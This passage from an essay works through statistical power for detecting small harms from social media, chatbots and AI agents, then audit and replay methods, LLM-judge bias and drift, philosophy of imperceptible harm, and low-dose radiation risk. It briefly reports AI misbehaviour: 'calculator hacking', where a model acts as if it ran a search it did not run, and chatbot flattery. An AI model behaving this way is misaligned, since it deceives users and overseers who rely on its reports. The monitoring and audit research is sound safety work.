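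Groups of that size give a standard error of about 0.0036 SD and an MDE of 0.010 SD. Kramer and colleagues report one of the other effects, a rise in negative words, as only 0.001 SD. That is probably a misprint, because the effect's t-statistic of 2.71 implies a size of about 0.01. They argue that an effect of 0.001 would not be negligible on Facebook, because it would change hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day, but their experiment had only a 6% chance of detecting an effect that small.

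The experiment also measured well-being only indirectly, by counting emotional words. These counts correlate with how people say they feel, but people may write less cheerfully to match their friends' tone without feeling any worse. Kramer and colleagues argue that mimicry alone cannot explain why removing positive posts also led people to use more negative words. Their argument rules out simple copying of words, but people could still have been adjusting their tone.

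Facebook could include so many people partly because it did not ask their permission. Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the American rules on research with human subjects. Verma was still concerned that the company's practices might not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

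### Giving up Facebook or Instagram

Asking for consent makes samples much smaller. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports two trials run with Meta before the 2020 American election. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users and ended up with 19,857 participants. The Instagram trial had 15,585 participants.

The researchers offered a random 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. They offered the rest, the control group, $25 to stay off for only the first week. Both groups gave up the platform for a while, so they had similar reasons to expect that it might affect them. At the end, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious during the previous four weeks, and the researchers combined the answers into one index.

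Staying off Facebook improved the index of emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations, and staying off Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Facebook effect would move a typical user from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. It is 22% as large as the average effect of psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy.

The standard errors can be calculated from the published results. A p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least as far from zero as the one observed if there is no true effect. The p-value for Instagram was 0.016, which puts the estimate 2.41 standard errors from zero. The estimate's size was 0.041, so the standard error was 0.041/2.41, or 0.017, and the MDE was 0.048. For Facebook, the width of the confidence interval implies a standard error of 0.0155 and an MDE of 0.043.

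The Instagram estimate is thus smaller than its MDE. The trials also had 61 primary and secondary outcomes, most of them political. After Allcott and colleagues adjusted for that number, the Facebook result remained significant (0.002), but the Instagram result did not (0.14).

Seven earlier trials of giving up social media for at least a week found an average improvement of 0.11 SD, nearly twice the Facebook estimate. None had more than 1,955 participants. The average width of their confidence intervals implies a standard error of about 0.07 and an MDE of 0.20. If the true effect was 0.06, a trial with that standard error would detect it 13% of the time, and only when its estimate was at least 0.14. One trial with 140 people reported 0.47. This pattern would be expected if small trials are easier to publish when chance has inflated their results, although the earlier trials also differed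 in length and timing.

Even the large trials measured only part of what people worry about. Participants who left Facebook moved about three quarters of the time they saved to other apps, and those who left Instagram moved all of it. The trials therefore compared each platform mostly with its substitutes, and a harm common to all social media would largely cancel out. The participants' friends also stayed on the platforms, so the trials could not detect any effect of a whole community leaving.

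### Chatbot trials without a significant effect

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. They assigned 981 people to use a chatbot that communicated by text, in a neutral voice or in an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations with it. They found no significant effect of these conditions on loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use.

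If the three modes had equal numbers of people, a comparison of any two involved about 654 people and had an MDE of 0.22 SD. A comparison of two of the nine combinations of mode and topic had an MDE of 0.38 SD. Adjusting for people's answers at the start of the trial would lower both figures. Without that adjustment, even a comparison of two whole modes would miss an effect three times as large as Facebook's more than a third of the time. The participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages, but the sample size for these comparisons is the number of people.

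People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they had. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already becoming lonelier may have turned to the chatbot. Such correlations can be misleading. When Allcott and colleagues applied standard non-experimental methods to their own data, the estimates were biased in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign.

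UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a smaller trial with 296 first-year university students. For two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot worked no better than the journal. With about 99 students per group, the minimum detectable effect (MDE) is roughly 0.40 SD before any adjustment, so the trial could have missed a moderate benefit or harm from the chatbot.

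### Giving up AI assistants

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did find an effect from giving up AI assistants altogether. The trial recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. A browser extension blocked the assistants for two weeks for 306 participants and for one day for the other 319.

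Loneliness fell by 0.099 SD more in the two-week group than in the one-day group (p = 0.028). Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, not for company. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an assistant replaces small exchanges with other people, such as asking a relative for a recipe.

In a two-sided test, a p-value of 0.028 corresponds to an estimate 2.20 standard errors from zero. The standard error is therefore 0.045 SD and the MDE is 0.13 SD, which is larger than the estimate of 0.10. The researchers had planned the trial to detect an effect of 0.3 SD. Surveying people repeatedly and adjusting for their loneliness at the start made it more sensitive than planned, but an effect of 0.10 was still near the limit of what it could detect.

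With this standard error, a result is significant only if the estimate is at least 0.088. The amount by which significant results exaggerate depends on the true effect:

| True reduction in loneliness | Chance of a significant result | Average exaggeration of significant results |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 SD | 91% | 1.05 times |
| 0.10 SD | 60% | 1.3 times |
| 0.06 SD | 27% | 1.9 times |
| 0.03 SD | 10% | 3.6 times |

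An estimate below the minimum detectable effect isn't necessarily wrong. Zhao and colleagues named loneliness as a main outcome in advance, so they would presumably have reported the result either way. But a paper with a null result would have had a different title and probably fewer readers, so the estimates in well-known studies tend to be exaggerated. If the effects of giving up such products are typically around 0.06 SD, the usual correction for noise would shrink the estimate from 0.099 to about 0.063. The 95% confidence interval for the original estimate, from 0.01 to 0.19, includes both trivial and substantial effects.

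### The number of outcomes and the follow-up

Zhao and colleagues did not adjust the loneliness result for the number of outcomes tested, because loneliness was one of two outcomes for which they had predicted the direction of the effect. The other, emotional state, showed no significant change. Dividing the 5% false alarm rate between the two would require a p-value below 0.025, which the loneliness result narrowly misses. Broader psychological well-being, a third primary outcome, also showed no significant change.

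The researchers also departed from their registered plan, which was to compare people's answers in the first and last surveys, by using all five surveys in their main analysis. They report that comparing only the first and last gave estimates of similar size and direction, but such a comparison is noisier. If its standard error were 0.068, as in the later follow-up, an estimate of 0.10 would have a p-value of 0.14.

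The best reason for confidence is that related outcomes moved in the same direction. The two-week group reported more in-person interactions (0.183 SD) and more social support (0.104 SD), and both results remained significant after adjustment for multiple tests. In daily surveys, the difference in the number of social interactions grew over the two weeks, as expected if people were gradually changing their habits. Loneliness also fell more among people who had used ChatGPT for longer, but not among those who used it more each day.

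Two weeks after the trial, 442 participants answered another survey. The two-week group was still less lonely, now by 0.164 SD (standard error 0.068, p = 0.016). This makes a momentary fluctuation less likely, but it is not an independent replication. If the two-week group happened to contain more people whose social lives were improving anyway, that would affect both surveys. The follow-up estimate is also too imprecise to show that the effect had grown.

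It is unclear why the effect would last after people could use AI again. The two-week group said they were still using it less, but usage records from the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference.

Unequal dropout could also explain part of the effect. In the two-week group, whose members could earn an $80 bonus, 85.9% completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% in the one-day group, where the bonus was $5.71. About one in seven of those who finished in the two-week group might therefore have dropped out if they had been in the one-day group. Dropout alone would explain the final difference of 0.099 only if loneliness fell by about 0.7 SD more among these people than among the others who finished. That seems unlikely, but a gap of 0.2 SD would account for over a quarter of the effect. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the data to allow for dropout and got similar estimates.

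The trial's null results are also weak evidence. Zhao and colleagues found no significant change in working time and suggest that people did not socialise at the expense of work. They estimated a fall of 0.045 SD, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.20 to a rise of 0.11. At follow-up, they estimated that emotional state had improved by 0.076 SD, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.22. Giving up ChatGPT may therefore improve mood as much as giving up Facebook, for which Allcott and colleagues found an improvement of 0.060 SD.

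### Sensitivity of the trials

| Trial | Comparison | People analysed | Estimated effect (SD) | Standard error | MDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kramer and colleagues | One week with fewer positive posts | 310,000 | 0.020 fewer positive words | 0.0036 | 0.010 |
| Allcott and colleagues, Facebook | Six weeks off or one | 17,802 | 0.060 better emotional state | 0.016 | 0.043 |
| Allcott and colleagues, Instagram | Six weeks off or one | 13,480 | 0.041 better emotional state | 0.017 | 0.048 |
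| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks without AI or one day | 625 | 0.099 less lonely | 0.045 | 0.13 |
| Fang and colleagues | Two modes of a chatbot | 654 | Not significant | 0.078 | 0.22 |
| UBC News | Chatbot or journal | 197 | Not significant | 0.14 | 0.40 |

The standard errors in the last two rows assume equal groups and no adjustment for earlier answers. The rows use similar units for different outcomes, and a change of a tenth of an SD in loneliness may not matter as much as the same change in happiness. The figures for Facebook and Instagram describe people who stayed away because of the payment, while the figure for AI covers everyone assigned to the two-week group. Nearly a fifth of the people in that group who finished had used AI at least once when they were supposed to abstain.

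By far the most sensitive experiment measured words that Facebook was already recording. The other trials measured feelings more directly, but they could include only people who agreed to answer questions. The same was true of the survey of Facebook's holdout group.

### Small changes to a product

Companies that oversee a feed or chatbot usually need to compare two versions of it. A new ranking formula or a slightly more flattering model will probably have a much smaller effect than the whole product. Suppose an update changes emotional state by a tenth as much as giving up Facebook did, or 0.006 SD. The number of people needed in each group is

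n ≈ 15.7/0.006² ≈ 436,000

or about 872,000 in total. For a tenth of the Instagram effect, the total is nearly 1.9 million. These people would all have to answer surveys. In the Facebook trial, about one in 600 of those invited completed the final survey. At that rate the company would have to invite about 520 million people, and paying each respondent the $25 that Allcott and colleagues offered for the two surveys would cost about $22 million. A survey inside the product might get more answers at lower cost, but the people who chose to answer could still be unusual.

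The effect of giving up a product is easier to detect than the effect of changing it, because giving it up removes everything the product does. During the Facebook trial, about 90% of the control group used the site on a typical day, compared with 15% to 20% of the people paid to stay away. Two versions of a feed may show mostly the same posts, and two versions of a chatbot may give nearly the same answer to most questions. Suppose every conversation does the same harm, and an update doubles the harm in one conversation in 20. The update would add only about 5% to the total harm. If the total effect on loneliness were 0.10 SD, the update would add 0.005 SD, and detecting that would take about 628,000 people per group.

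Longer exposure could make a small change easier to detect if its effects accumulate. The experiments above lasted between one and six weeks, so they provide little evidence about the effects of years of use. A short break also may not reverse effects that built up over years.

A trial in which people give up a whole product can also miss a harm that a narrower comparison would find. Suppose a chatbot's practical help improves its users' emotional state by 0.05 SD and its flattery worsens it by the same amount. People who gave up the chatbot would feel no different on average, however many took part. A comparison with an equally helpful but less flattering version could detect the harm with about 6,300 people per group, but the company would first have to suspect flattery and build that version.

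## Inspecting decisions instead of outcomes

A reader can see from a chatbot's replies that it flatters its users, without a trial of thousands of people. Detecting the flattery through changes in users' well-being is hard because a person's mood depends on many other things in their life, and an experiment has to average out that variation. The record of a single decision contains far less of this variation.

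Suppose the shopping agent loses its 5 cents per purchase in a way a reviewer can recognise. In 1% of purchases, it pays $5 too much although the same page offered the identical product for less. The monthly SD of $100 hides these losses in the spending data, but a reviewer who opens the purchase record sees both prices. The overpayment is zero in 99% of purchases and $5 in the rest, so its SD is only 50 cents. Reviewing 10,000 random purchases would measure the average loss to within about 1 cent, whereas a month-long experiment on all 10 million users measures it to within 12 cents.

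Outcomes can also make harmful behavior look good, as users' ratings did for GPT-4o. Sharma and colleagues found that user-rated Claude conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher thumbs-up rate than the baseline.

### Random review

In the simplest audit, reviewers judge a random sample of decisions. The rule of three can be rearranged to give the sample size they need. If a share p of decisions is faulty, reviewers have a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty decision in a sample of about 3/p. If 1% of decisions are faulty, that is about 300 reviews.

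Reviewing 300 decisions at one minute each takes five hours, whether the service has a million users or a billion. Estimating the fault rate takes longer. Three faults in 300 reviews are compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 2.9%, while 100 faults in 10,000 reviews narrow the range to between 0.8% and 1.2%. Finding a rare fault also takes many reviews, about 3 million if it occurs in one decision per million.

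### Replaying logged cases through two versions

Before an upgrade, a company can run the old and new versions on the same logged cases and read only the decisions that differ. If the new version changes 0.1% of decisions, a million cases yield about 1,000 changed decisions, which one person could read in about 17 hours at a minute each. A random sample of 1,000 of the new version's decisions would contain only about one changed decision.

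Using the same cases also removes noise. If A and B are the two versions' scores on a case, then

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives an example in which this pairing reduces the variance by a third, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that the variance can fall to zero when the scores are perfectly correlated. The scores of two versions of one product may be close to perfectly correlated. If the old version errs in 10% of cases and the new one errs in the same cases plus another 0.1% of all cases, the increase is 32 standard errors when both versions handle the same million cases and 2.4 when each handles a separate million.

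Language models often answer the same question differently on different runs, which makes it harder to tell which changes an upgrade caused. If two runs of the old version differ in 2% of cases, comparing the old version with the new one produces about 21,000 differences, of which the upgrade caused 1,000. Running the old version twice shows how many differences to expect by chance, but it doesn't show which of the 21,000 are due to chance.

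Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested replay at OpenAI on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four model releases. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Sample recent conversations at random and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Use an automated audit to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
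4. Use AI graders to measure how often each known kind occurs, and record the rates as forecasts.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations and compare.

OpenAI's usual tests consist of prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Among the kinds of misbehaviour that both methods covered, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. Replay predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the usual tests predicted 7. When smaller changes are included, replay predicted 20 of 27 and the usual tests predicted 16, a much smaller lead.

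The forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, they were no better on average than assuming nothing would change. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real product, which engineers may be able to fix.

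After GPT-5.4's release, an audit of about 700,000 replies found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers calculate that the audit would probably have found any new kind that occurred in at least 0.003% of replies, assuming it detects every kind that appears ten times or more. In a service that produces 100 million replies a day, misbehaviour just below that rate would occur almost 3,000 times a day.

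Replay is harder for agents because their decisions depend on what websites and other tools return. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that gives the new model the stored results of the old model's tool calls and compares the two models' conclusions step by step. But if a new shopping agent types a different search, no stored result exists. Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the missing results for coding agents. When that model had access to the original code and past tool results, an AI judge could not tell real sessions from simulated ones.

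Someone still has to work out what the changed decisions have in common. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau et al., 2026) describes a way to automate this. A language model reads about 20 pairs of responses on one topic and proposes a difference between the two versions of the model that wrote them. A second language model uses that description to score new responses without knowing which version wrote each one. The method keeps the description if the scores distinguish the two versions after a statistical correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%.

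To test the method, Pope and colleagues secretly instructed one copy of a model to adopt a personality. They tried 36 personalities four times each, and in every run at least one surviving description matched the personality. This was a fairly easy test because a personality can affect nearly every response. If an upgrade changed one response in 1,000, a set of 20 pairs would include a changed response only 2% of the time.

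### Audits that choose where to look

Reviewers who sample decisions at random spend most of their effort on sound ones. An experienced auditor would rather follow suspicions and stop when the answer is clear, but ordinary statistical tests are not valid when the auditor chooses which cases to check and when to stop during the audit. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) solve this problem with e-processes, the betting method used for continuous monitoring.

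The auditor first sets a required accuracy and a minimum group size, such as 5% of all cases. In each round, the auditor picks a group where the system looks weak, draws a random case from it, has someone label the result, and bets that the system's accuracy in that group is below the requirement. If every large enough group meets the requirement, no choice of groups makes these bets favourable, so the false alarm rate stays at or below 5%. After a set number of rounds, a second gambler starts betting that the chosen groups meet the requirement. The system passes the audit if the second gambler wins before the auditor does.

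Zhou and colleagues applied this to a language model that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as unstable housing, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, above the required 83%, but its accuracy in the 28 categories ranged from 58% to 100%. The automated auditor was not given the category of each case, but it learned to concentrate on the categories where the model was weak. The formula for detection delay gives an average of about 17 labels for an auditor who samples only the worst category and bets on 58% accuracy. In some of the experiments, 20 labels were enough.

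Passing such an audit means little if the auditor is weak. In simulations, auditors who followed a fixed plan often passed a faulty system. The audit also gives no estimate of how common faults are overall, because the auditor looks for bad cases.

### Faults the judge misses or invents

If a fault occurs in 1% of decisions and a reviewer notices it only half the time, the reviewer has a 78% chance of finding it in 300 reviews. Doubling the number of reviews to 600 brings the chance back to 95%. More reviews do not help if the reviewer does not consider the behaviour a fault or, like some of GPT-4o's testers, senses only that something is slightly off.

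AI judges make large samples affordable, but they also flag sound decisions. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the resulting bias. If r is the true fault rate, s the share of faults the judge catches and f the share of sound decisions it wrongly flags, then

flagged rate = s × r + f × (1 − r)

If r is 1%, s is 90% and f is 2%, the judge flags 2.9% of decisions, however many it reads. A company that knows s and f can solve the equation for r. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same equation to adjust the pass mark, so a company that tolerates a 1% fault rate would compare the flagged rate with 2.9%.

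The company also has to estimate s and f from decisions that people have labelled. Lee and colleagues show that as the judge reads more decisions, the remaining uncertainty comes entirely from this labelled set. If people have labelled 1,000 sound decisions, the corrected fault rate is 1% give or take 1 percentage point, even if the judge has read a billion decisions. Reducing the margin to 0.2 points would take about 25,000 labels. People could get the same 0.2-point margin without the judge by reviewing 10,000 random decisions.

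For a rare fault, it is better to use the judge as a filter. If people check 1,000 flagged decisions, they will find that about 31% are real faults. The faults the judge caught are then estimated at 0.9% of all decisions, with a margin of error of less than 0.1 percentage points. This estimate omits the faults the judge missed, which people can find only by checking decisions it did not flag.

Comparisons between versions can be wrong if the judge grades one version more accurately than the other. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measures a judge's quality by J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. On biology questions, two AI judges had J values of 0.38 and 0.53 for one model's answers but 0.09 and 0.18 for the other's. Correcting both models' results with one shared set of labels produced a confident estimate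 that favoured the wrong model. Fiedler recommends labelling answers from both models and reporting J for each.

Judges that choose between two answers may also prefer long or elaborate ones. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, found that GPT-4o-mini chose the more elaborate answer in every pair with equal content. They show that comparisons alone cannot separate this bias from quality. In the usual model, the judge's choice between answers a and b depends on

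(qₐ − q_b) + c × (xₐ − x_b)

where q is quality, x is elaborateness and c is the strength of the bias. Adding any number times x to each answer's quality and subtracting that number from c leaves every predicted choice the same. In 48 sets of real judgments, 26 times as many comparisons provided no further information about c. A company can get that information by showing the judge the same content in a plain and an elaborate form. A few trusted labels can show whether a correction helps. The bias was strong in several cheap judges, while correcting for it made no difference with the most capable ones.

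### Drift in the judge

Many judges are commercial models that their providers can update without notice. If scores fall, the product may have become worse or the judge may have become stricter. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, separates the two with a fixed set of items that people labelled before monitoring began:

1. The judge scores a sample of the product's new output, and a betting monitor watches for a fall in quality.
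2. After every five new items, the judge also re-scores one of 200 labelled items.
3. A second betting monitor watches the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels.
4. If the second monitor raises an alarm first, or soon enough after the first monitor, the company blames the judge. Otherwise it blames the product.

A change in the product cannot affect the labelled items, so only a change in the judge can move the gap.

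Li tested the method on ratings of AI assistants' answers and on ratings of summaries, with 60 simulated streams of 1,200 items for each condition. The common practice is to run an ordinary test on a rolling window of recent scores after each new observation. When nothing had changed, this practice gave false alarms on 75% of the answer streams and 67% of the summary streams. The betting monitor gave false alarms on about 3% of the streams for both.

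When Li replaced the judge with a newer, slightly more lenient model, the method identified the change in all 60 streams of answers and in 50 of the 60 streams of summaries. A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test because it made the product look worse. With a window of 300 items for the second alarm, the method attributed the apparent decline to the judge in 110 of 120 streams of answers and in all 120 streams of summaries. In half of these streams the product had also become worse, but the method is designed not to report the product's decline until the company has dealt with the judge.

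The labelled set must be large enough for the second monitor to keep up. With a window of 50 and only 50 labelled items, re-scored a quarter as often, the method wrongly attributed to the product 48 of 60 simulated changes in the judge on the answers.

### From a fault rate to an amount of harm

Inspection measures how often a fault occurs, but usually not how much harm follows. The record of an overpriced purchase shows the overpayment. The record of a chatbot praising a bad business idea ends before the user decides whether to invest. To estimate the total, the company needs a separate figure for the harm per fault:

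total harm = number of decisions × fault rate × average harm per fault

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a month, and a replay suggests that an upgrade will make it encourage bad business ideas in 0.1% of them, or 10,000 a month. This forecast is accurate to within a factor of 2. A separate study puts the average loss at $100 per case, accurate to within a factor of 5. The best estimate of the total loss is $1 million a month. Because both figures could be wrong in the same direction, the total could be off by up to a factor of 10, which puts it anywhere from $100,000 to $10 million a month.

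If the two errors are independent, they are unlikely to both be that bad, and the combined factor is e^√((ln 2)² + (ln 5)²), or 5.8, which gives a range of about $170,000 to $5.8 million. Knowing the fault rate exactly would reduce the factor only from 5.8 to 5, so the company should spend any further money on studying the harm per case.

That study has to measure outcomes, but inspection can make it much more sensitive. Suppose the shopping agent's $5 fault arrived with an upgrade, and the company runs both versions on every live purchase. The versions make different choices for 1% of users, or 100,000 people a month. For these people, the company randomly chooses which version's purchase goes through, then compares their spending. The average loss is $5 in this group, compared with 5 cents across all users, so the chance of detecting it rises from 12% to nearly 100%. The margin of error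 on the total monthly loss falls from $1.24 million to $124,000.

This works only for outcomes the company can measure, and it assumes that each fault causes harm separately. Sharma and colleagues argue that small distortions in a person's beliefs or choices can compound. If one flattering reply is harmless but a hundred change how someone makes decisions, multiplying the number of replies by the harm from one would give zero harm.

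## Whether a harm too small to detect can be ignored

Some harms escape both large experiments and careful reviewers. A company could argue that it may ignore them:

1. If a large test detects no effect, any effect it missed is tiny for each person.
2. Effects that are tiny for each person do not matter.
3. So the test missed nothing that matters.

It is often wrong to assume that an undetected harm is small. A test with many messages but only a few hundred people can miss a moderate effect, as the chatbot trials could have. A tiny average harm can also hide a large harm to a few people, as with the unwanted subscriptions.

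The shopping agent's original fault is different, because it costs nearly everyone about 5 cents. In that case, the argument depends on the claim that tiny effects do not matter.

### Parfit's harmless torturers

The philosopher Derek Parfit attacked that claim in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with an example that Sanchez (2014) quotes in full in *Harrassment, Racism, & “Harmless Torturers”*. In the "Bad Old Days", each of a thousand torturers inflicted severe pain on one victim. Now each torturer presses a button that turns a switch once on each of the thousand victims' instruments. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse.

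If tiny effects did not matter, spreading each torturer's harm thinly over all the victims would make all thousand torturers innocent without relieving anyone's pain. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because of harms too small for anyone to perceive. He also thought at first that we must sometimes judge acts by what a group does together, but in *What We Together Do* (1988) he withdrew this second claim and held that we never need to appeal to the group's effects.

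The company has less of an excuse than any single torturer because it is in the position of all thousand together. If one torturer stopped, the victims would feel no better, but if the company repaired its agent, the users would save the full $500,000 a month.

The company can use the torturers' excuse again if it judges each upgrade separately. Suppose twelve monthly upgrades each add 5 cents to what each user loses per month. By the end of the year, the agent costs each user 60 cents a month, or $6 million a month across all 10 million users. If the company tests each version against the previous one on 40,000 people, each test raises an alarm about as often as it would for a harmless upgrade. Comparing the twelfth upgrade with the original version on all 10 million users would almost certainly reveal the loss.

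### Kagan and Nefsky on imperceptible contributions

In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) argues that small contributions matter because any of them might trigger a larger harm. Suppose a butcher orders 25 more chickens each time 25 have sold. Most purchases change nothing, but a shopper who does not know the count has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer. The expected harm is therefore one chicken's suffering, and it would be the same if the butcher ordered after every 50 or 100 sales, in batches of that size.

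Small losses of money can work the same way. Suppose users' bank balances at the end of the month are spread evenly over a $1,000 range that includes zero. Losing 5 cents then pushes one user in 20,000 into overdraft, or 500 of the 10 million. If the bank charges $30 for an overdraft, these users together pay $15,000 a month in fees on top of the original loss.

Pain is a harder case because it seems pain has to be felt to be bad. Kagan imagines a torture machine with a thousand switches, each of which raises the current too little for the victim to notice, though all thousand together cause agony. Kagan doubts that pain can get worse without feeling worse, so Parfit's claim that harm can be imperceptible does not help here.

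Kagan argues that no such machine could exist. Suppose someone asks the victim at each setting whether they are in pain. The victim says "no" with no switches on and "yes" with all of them on. If no single switch changed the answer, it would still be "no" at the end. So at least one switch must make a difference to how the victim feels, and anyone who turns on a switch without knowing which one it is risks making the pain worse.

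Kagan suggests that the victim might report mild discomfort 11 times in 100 instead of 10. An experimenter would need about 15,000 reports at each setting to detect this difference, by the usual sample size formula. The victim's experience would differ between the settings, but a few comparisons would not reveal the change.

Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, summarises an earlier reply to Kagan, which holds that in some cases a person's act has no chance of making a difference. The strongest support for this is the vagueness of words like "pain". Someone naming a series of colours that shade from red to orange must stop saying "red" at some point, but the colours on either side may look identical. A victim's answer about whether they are in pain could likewise change without any change in feeling.

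Kagan's best response is that the victim is spontaneously describing how the pain feels, so if the descriptions reliably differ, the pain feels different. In *Making a vague difference*, Gunnemyr (2024) thinks that Nefsky found serious shortcomings in Kagan's argument but did not refute its conclusion. According to Gunnemyr, the best theories of vagueness imply that every case of this kind has a threshold.

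Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, discusses another of Parfit's examples, in which ten thousand people can each pour a pint of water into a cart for ten thousand thirsty men. One pint gives each man only about a drop. Nefsky argues that adding a pint can still help relieve their thirst, even if it does not change the outcome by itself, and so does not conclude that people may ignore small contributions.

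*The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson, 2018) criticises the calculation of expected harm itself. As *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) describes the point, someone who knows about buffers in a supply chain may be confident that one purchase is nowhere near a threshold, so its expected harm is much smaller than the average. This may excuse an individual shopper, but it does little to excuse a company whose product affects millions of purchases, because a change that large will cross many thresholds.

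### Harm that nobody feels and harm that no test detects

These philosophers are concerned with harm that the victim cannot perceive, not with harm that an analyst cannot detect. The two can occur separately:

| | The person notices | The person does not notice |
|---|---|---|
| A test can detect it | Netflix's faulty update, which stopped videos from playing | One fewer positive word every five weeks in the Facebook experiment |
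| A test cannot detect it | A cancer caused by a low dose of radiation | The shopping agent's 5-cent loss |

The cancer patient's suffering is obvious, but nobody can tell which cancers the radiation caused, and the extra cases are too few to detect among the many that would have occurred anyway. Doubts about imperceptible pain are irrelevant to such a harm. They are also largely irrelevant to the 5-cent loss, because a user who saw both prices would know they had paid more.

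Shrader-Frechette's *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics* (1987) applied Parfit's argument to the Chernobyl explosion and the toxic leak at Bhopal. Besides killing people or making them ill, these disasters allegedly caused many others slight harms that they could not perceive.

### Low-dose radiation

Radiation scientists have dealt with undetectable harm for decades. The physicist Alvin Weinberg introduced the term "trans-scientific" in *Science and Trans-Science* (1972) for factual questions that people can ask of science but science cannot answer. One example was whether 150 millirems of radiation, slightly less than the yearly dose that standards bodies then accepted for the public, causes mutations in mice.

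Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems would raise the rate by 0.5%. Weinberg reported that detecting that increase directly at 95% confidence would take 8 billion mice. At 60% confidence it would still take 195 million, and a harmless dose would appear harmful 40% of the time. Weinberg added that no finite experiment can prove anything completely harmless.

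For people, Land (2007), in *Low-Dose Extrapolation of Radiation-Related Risk*, gives a simplified example. Over 30 years, 10% of a population would normally get cancer. A dose of 1 gray (Gy) doubles that risk, and smaller doses raise it in proportion. Land calculates how many exposed people researchers would need for 80% power:

| Dose | Added risk | People needed | Extra cancers among them |
|---|---|---|---|
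| 1 Gy | 10 percentage points | 80 | 8 |
| 0.1 Gy | 1 point | 6,400 | 64 |
| 0.01 Gy | 0.1 points | 620,000 | 620 |
| 0.001 Gy | 0.01 points | 62 million | 6,200 |

As the dose falls, the number of cancers that researchers can miss rises. The undetected total for the shopping agent follows the same pattern, but here each unit of harm is a case of cancer. Land's figures assume that researchers know the normal cancer rate exactly. If they had to estimate it, the study would need about twice as many people. Researchers would also have to rule out every other factor that could raise the risk from 10% to 10.1%.

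*Cancer risks attributable to low doses of ionizing radiation* (Brenner, Doll and colleagues, 2003) reports good evidence that single exposures as low as about 10 to 50 millisieverts (mSv) increase cancer risk. People receive about 3 mSv a year from natural sources. Researchers will probably never measure the risk directly at much lower doses, but Brenner and colleagues say this does not show whether the risk exists.

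Regulators therefore estimate low-dose risks from the effects of higher doses. Most use the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that at low doses the added risk is proportional to the dose and that no dose is completely safe. Brenner and colleagues support it with an argument about cells:

1. Studies of X-rays before birth link a dose of about 10 mSv to an increase in childhood cancer.
2. At that dose, most cell nuclei are crossed by only one or a few electron tracks, too far apart to act together.
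3. A tenth of the dose means about a tenth as many damaged cells, but the damage to each is of the same kind.
4. The risk should therefore also fall to about a tenth.

The true relationship could have another shape. Gloag (1980), in *Risks of low-level radiation*, gives estimates of the extra cancer deaths if a million people each received 0.1 Gy: 1,671 from a linear model, 95 from a model in which risk grows with the square of the dose, and 766 from a mixture of the two. Land (1981), in *Statistical limitations in relation to sample size*, explains that data seldom settle such disagreements because flexible models give unstable estimates, and the stable estimates from simple models depend on arbitrary assumptions.

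Critics of the linear model object when its supporters appeal to undetectability. *Epidemiology Without Biology* quotes the epidemiologist John Boice on the impossibility of detecting "a tiny signal against a huge background noise", and calls such appeals a "nondetectability mantra". The critics have a point, because a failure to find harm cannot support a model that predicts harm too small to find. But they face the same difficulty, since, as Land notes, a threshold below which radiation is harmless would be as hard to prove as the harm itself.

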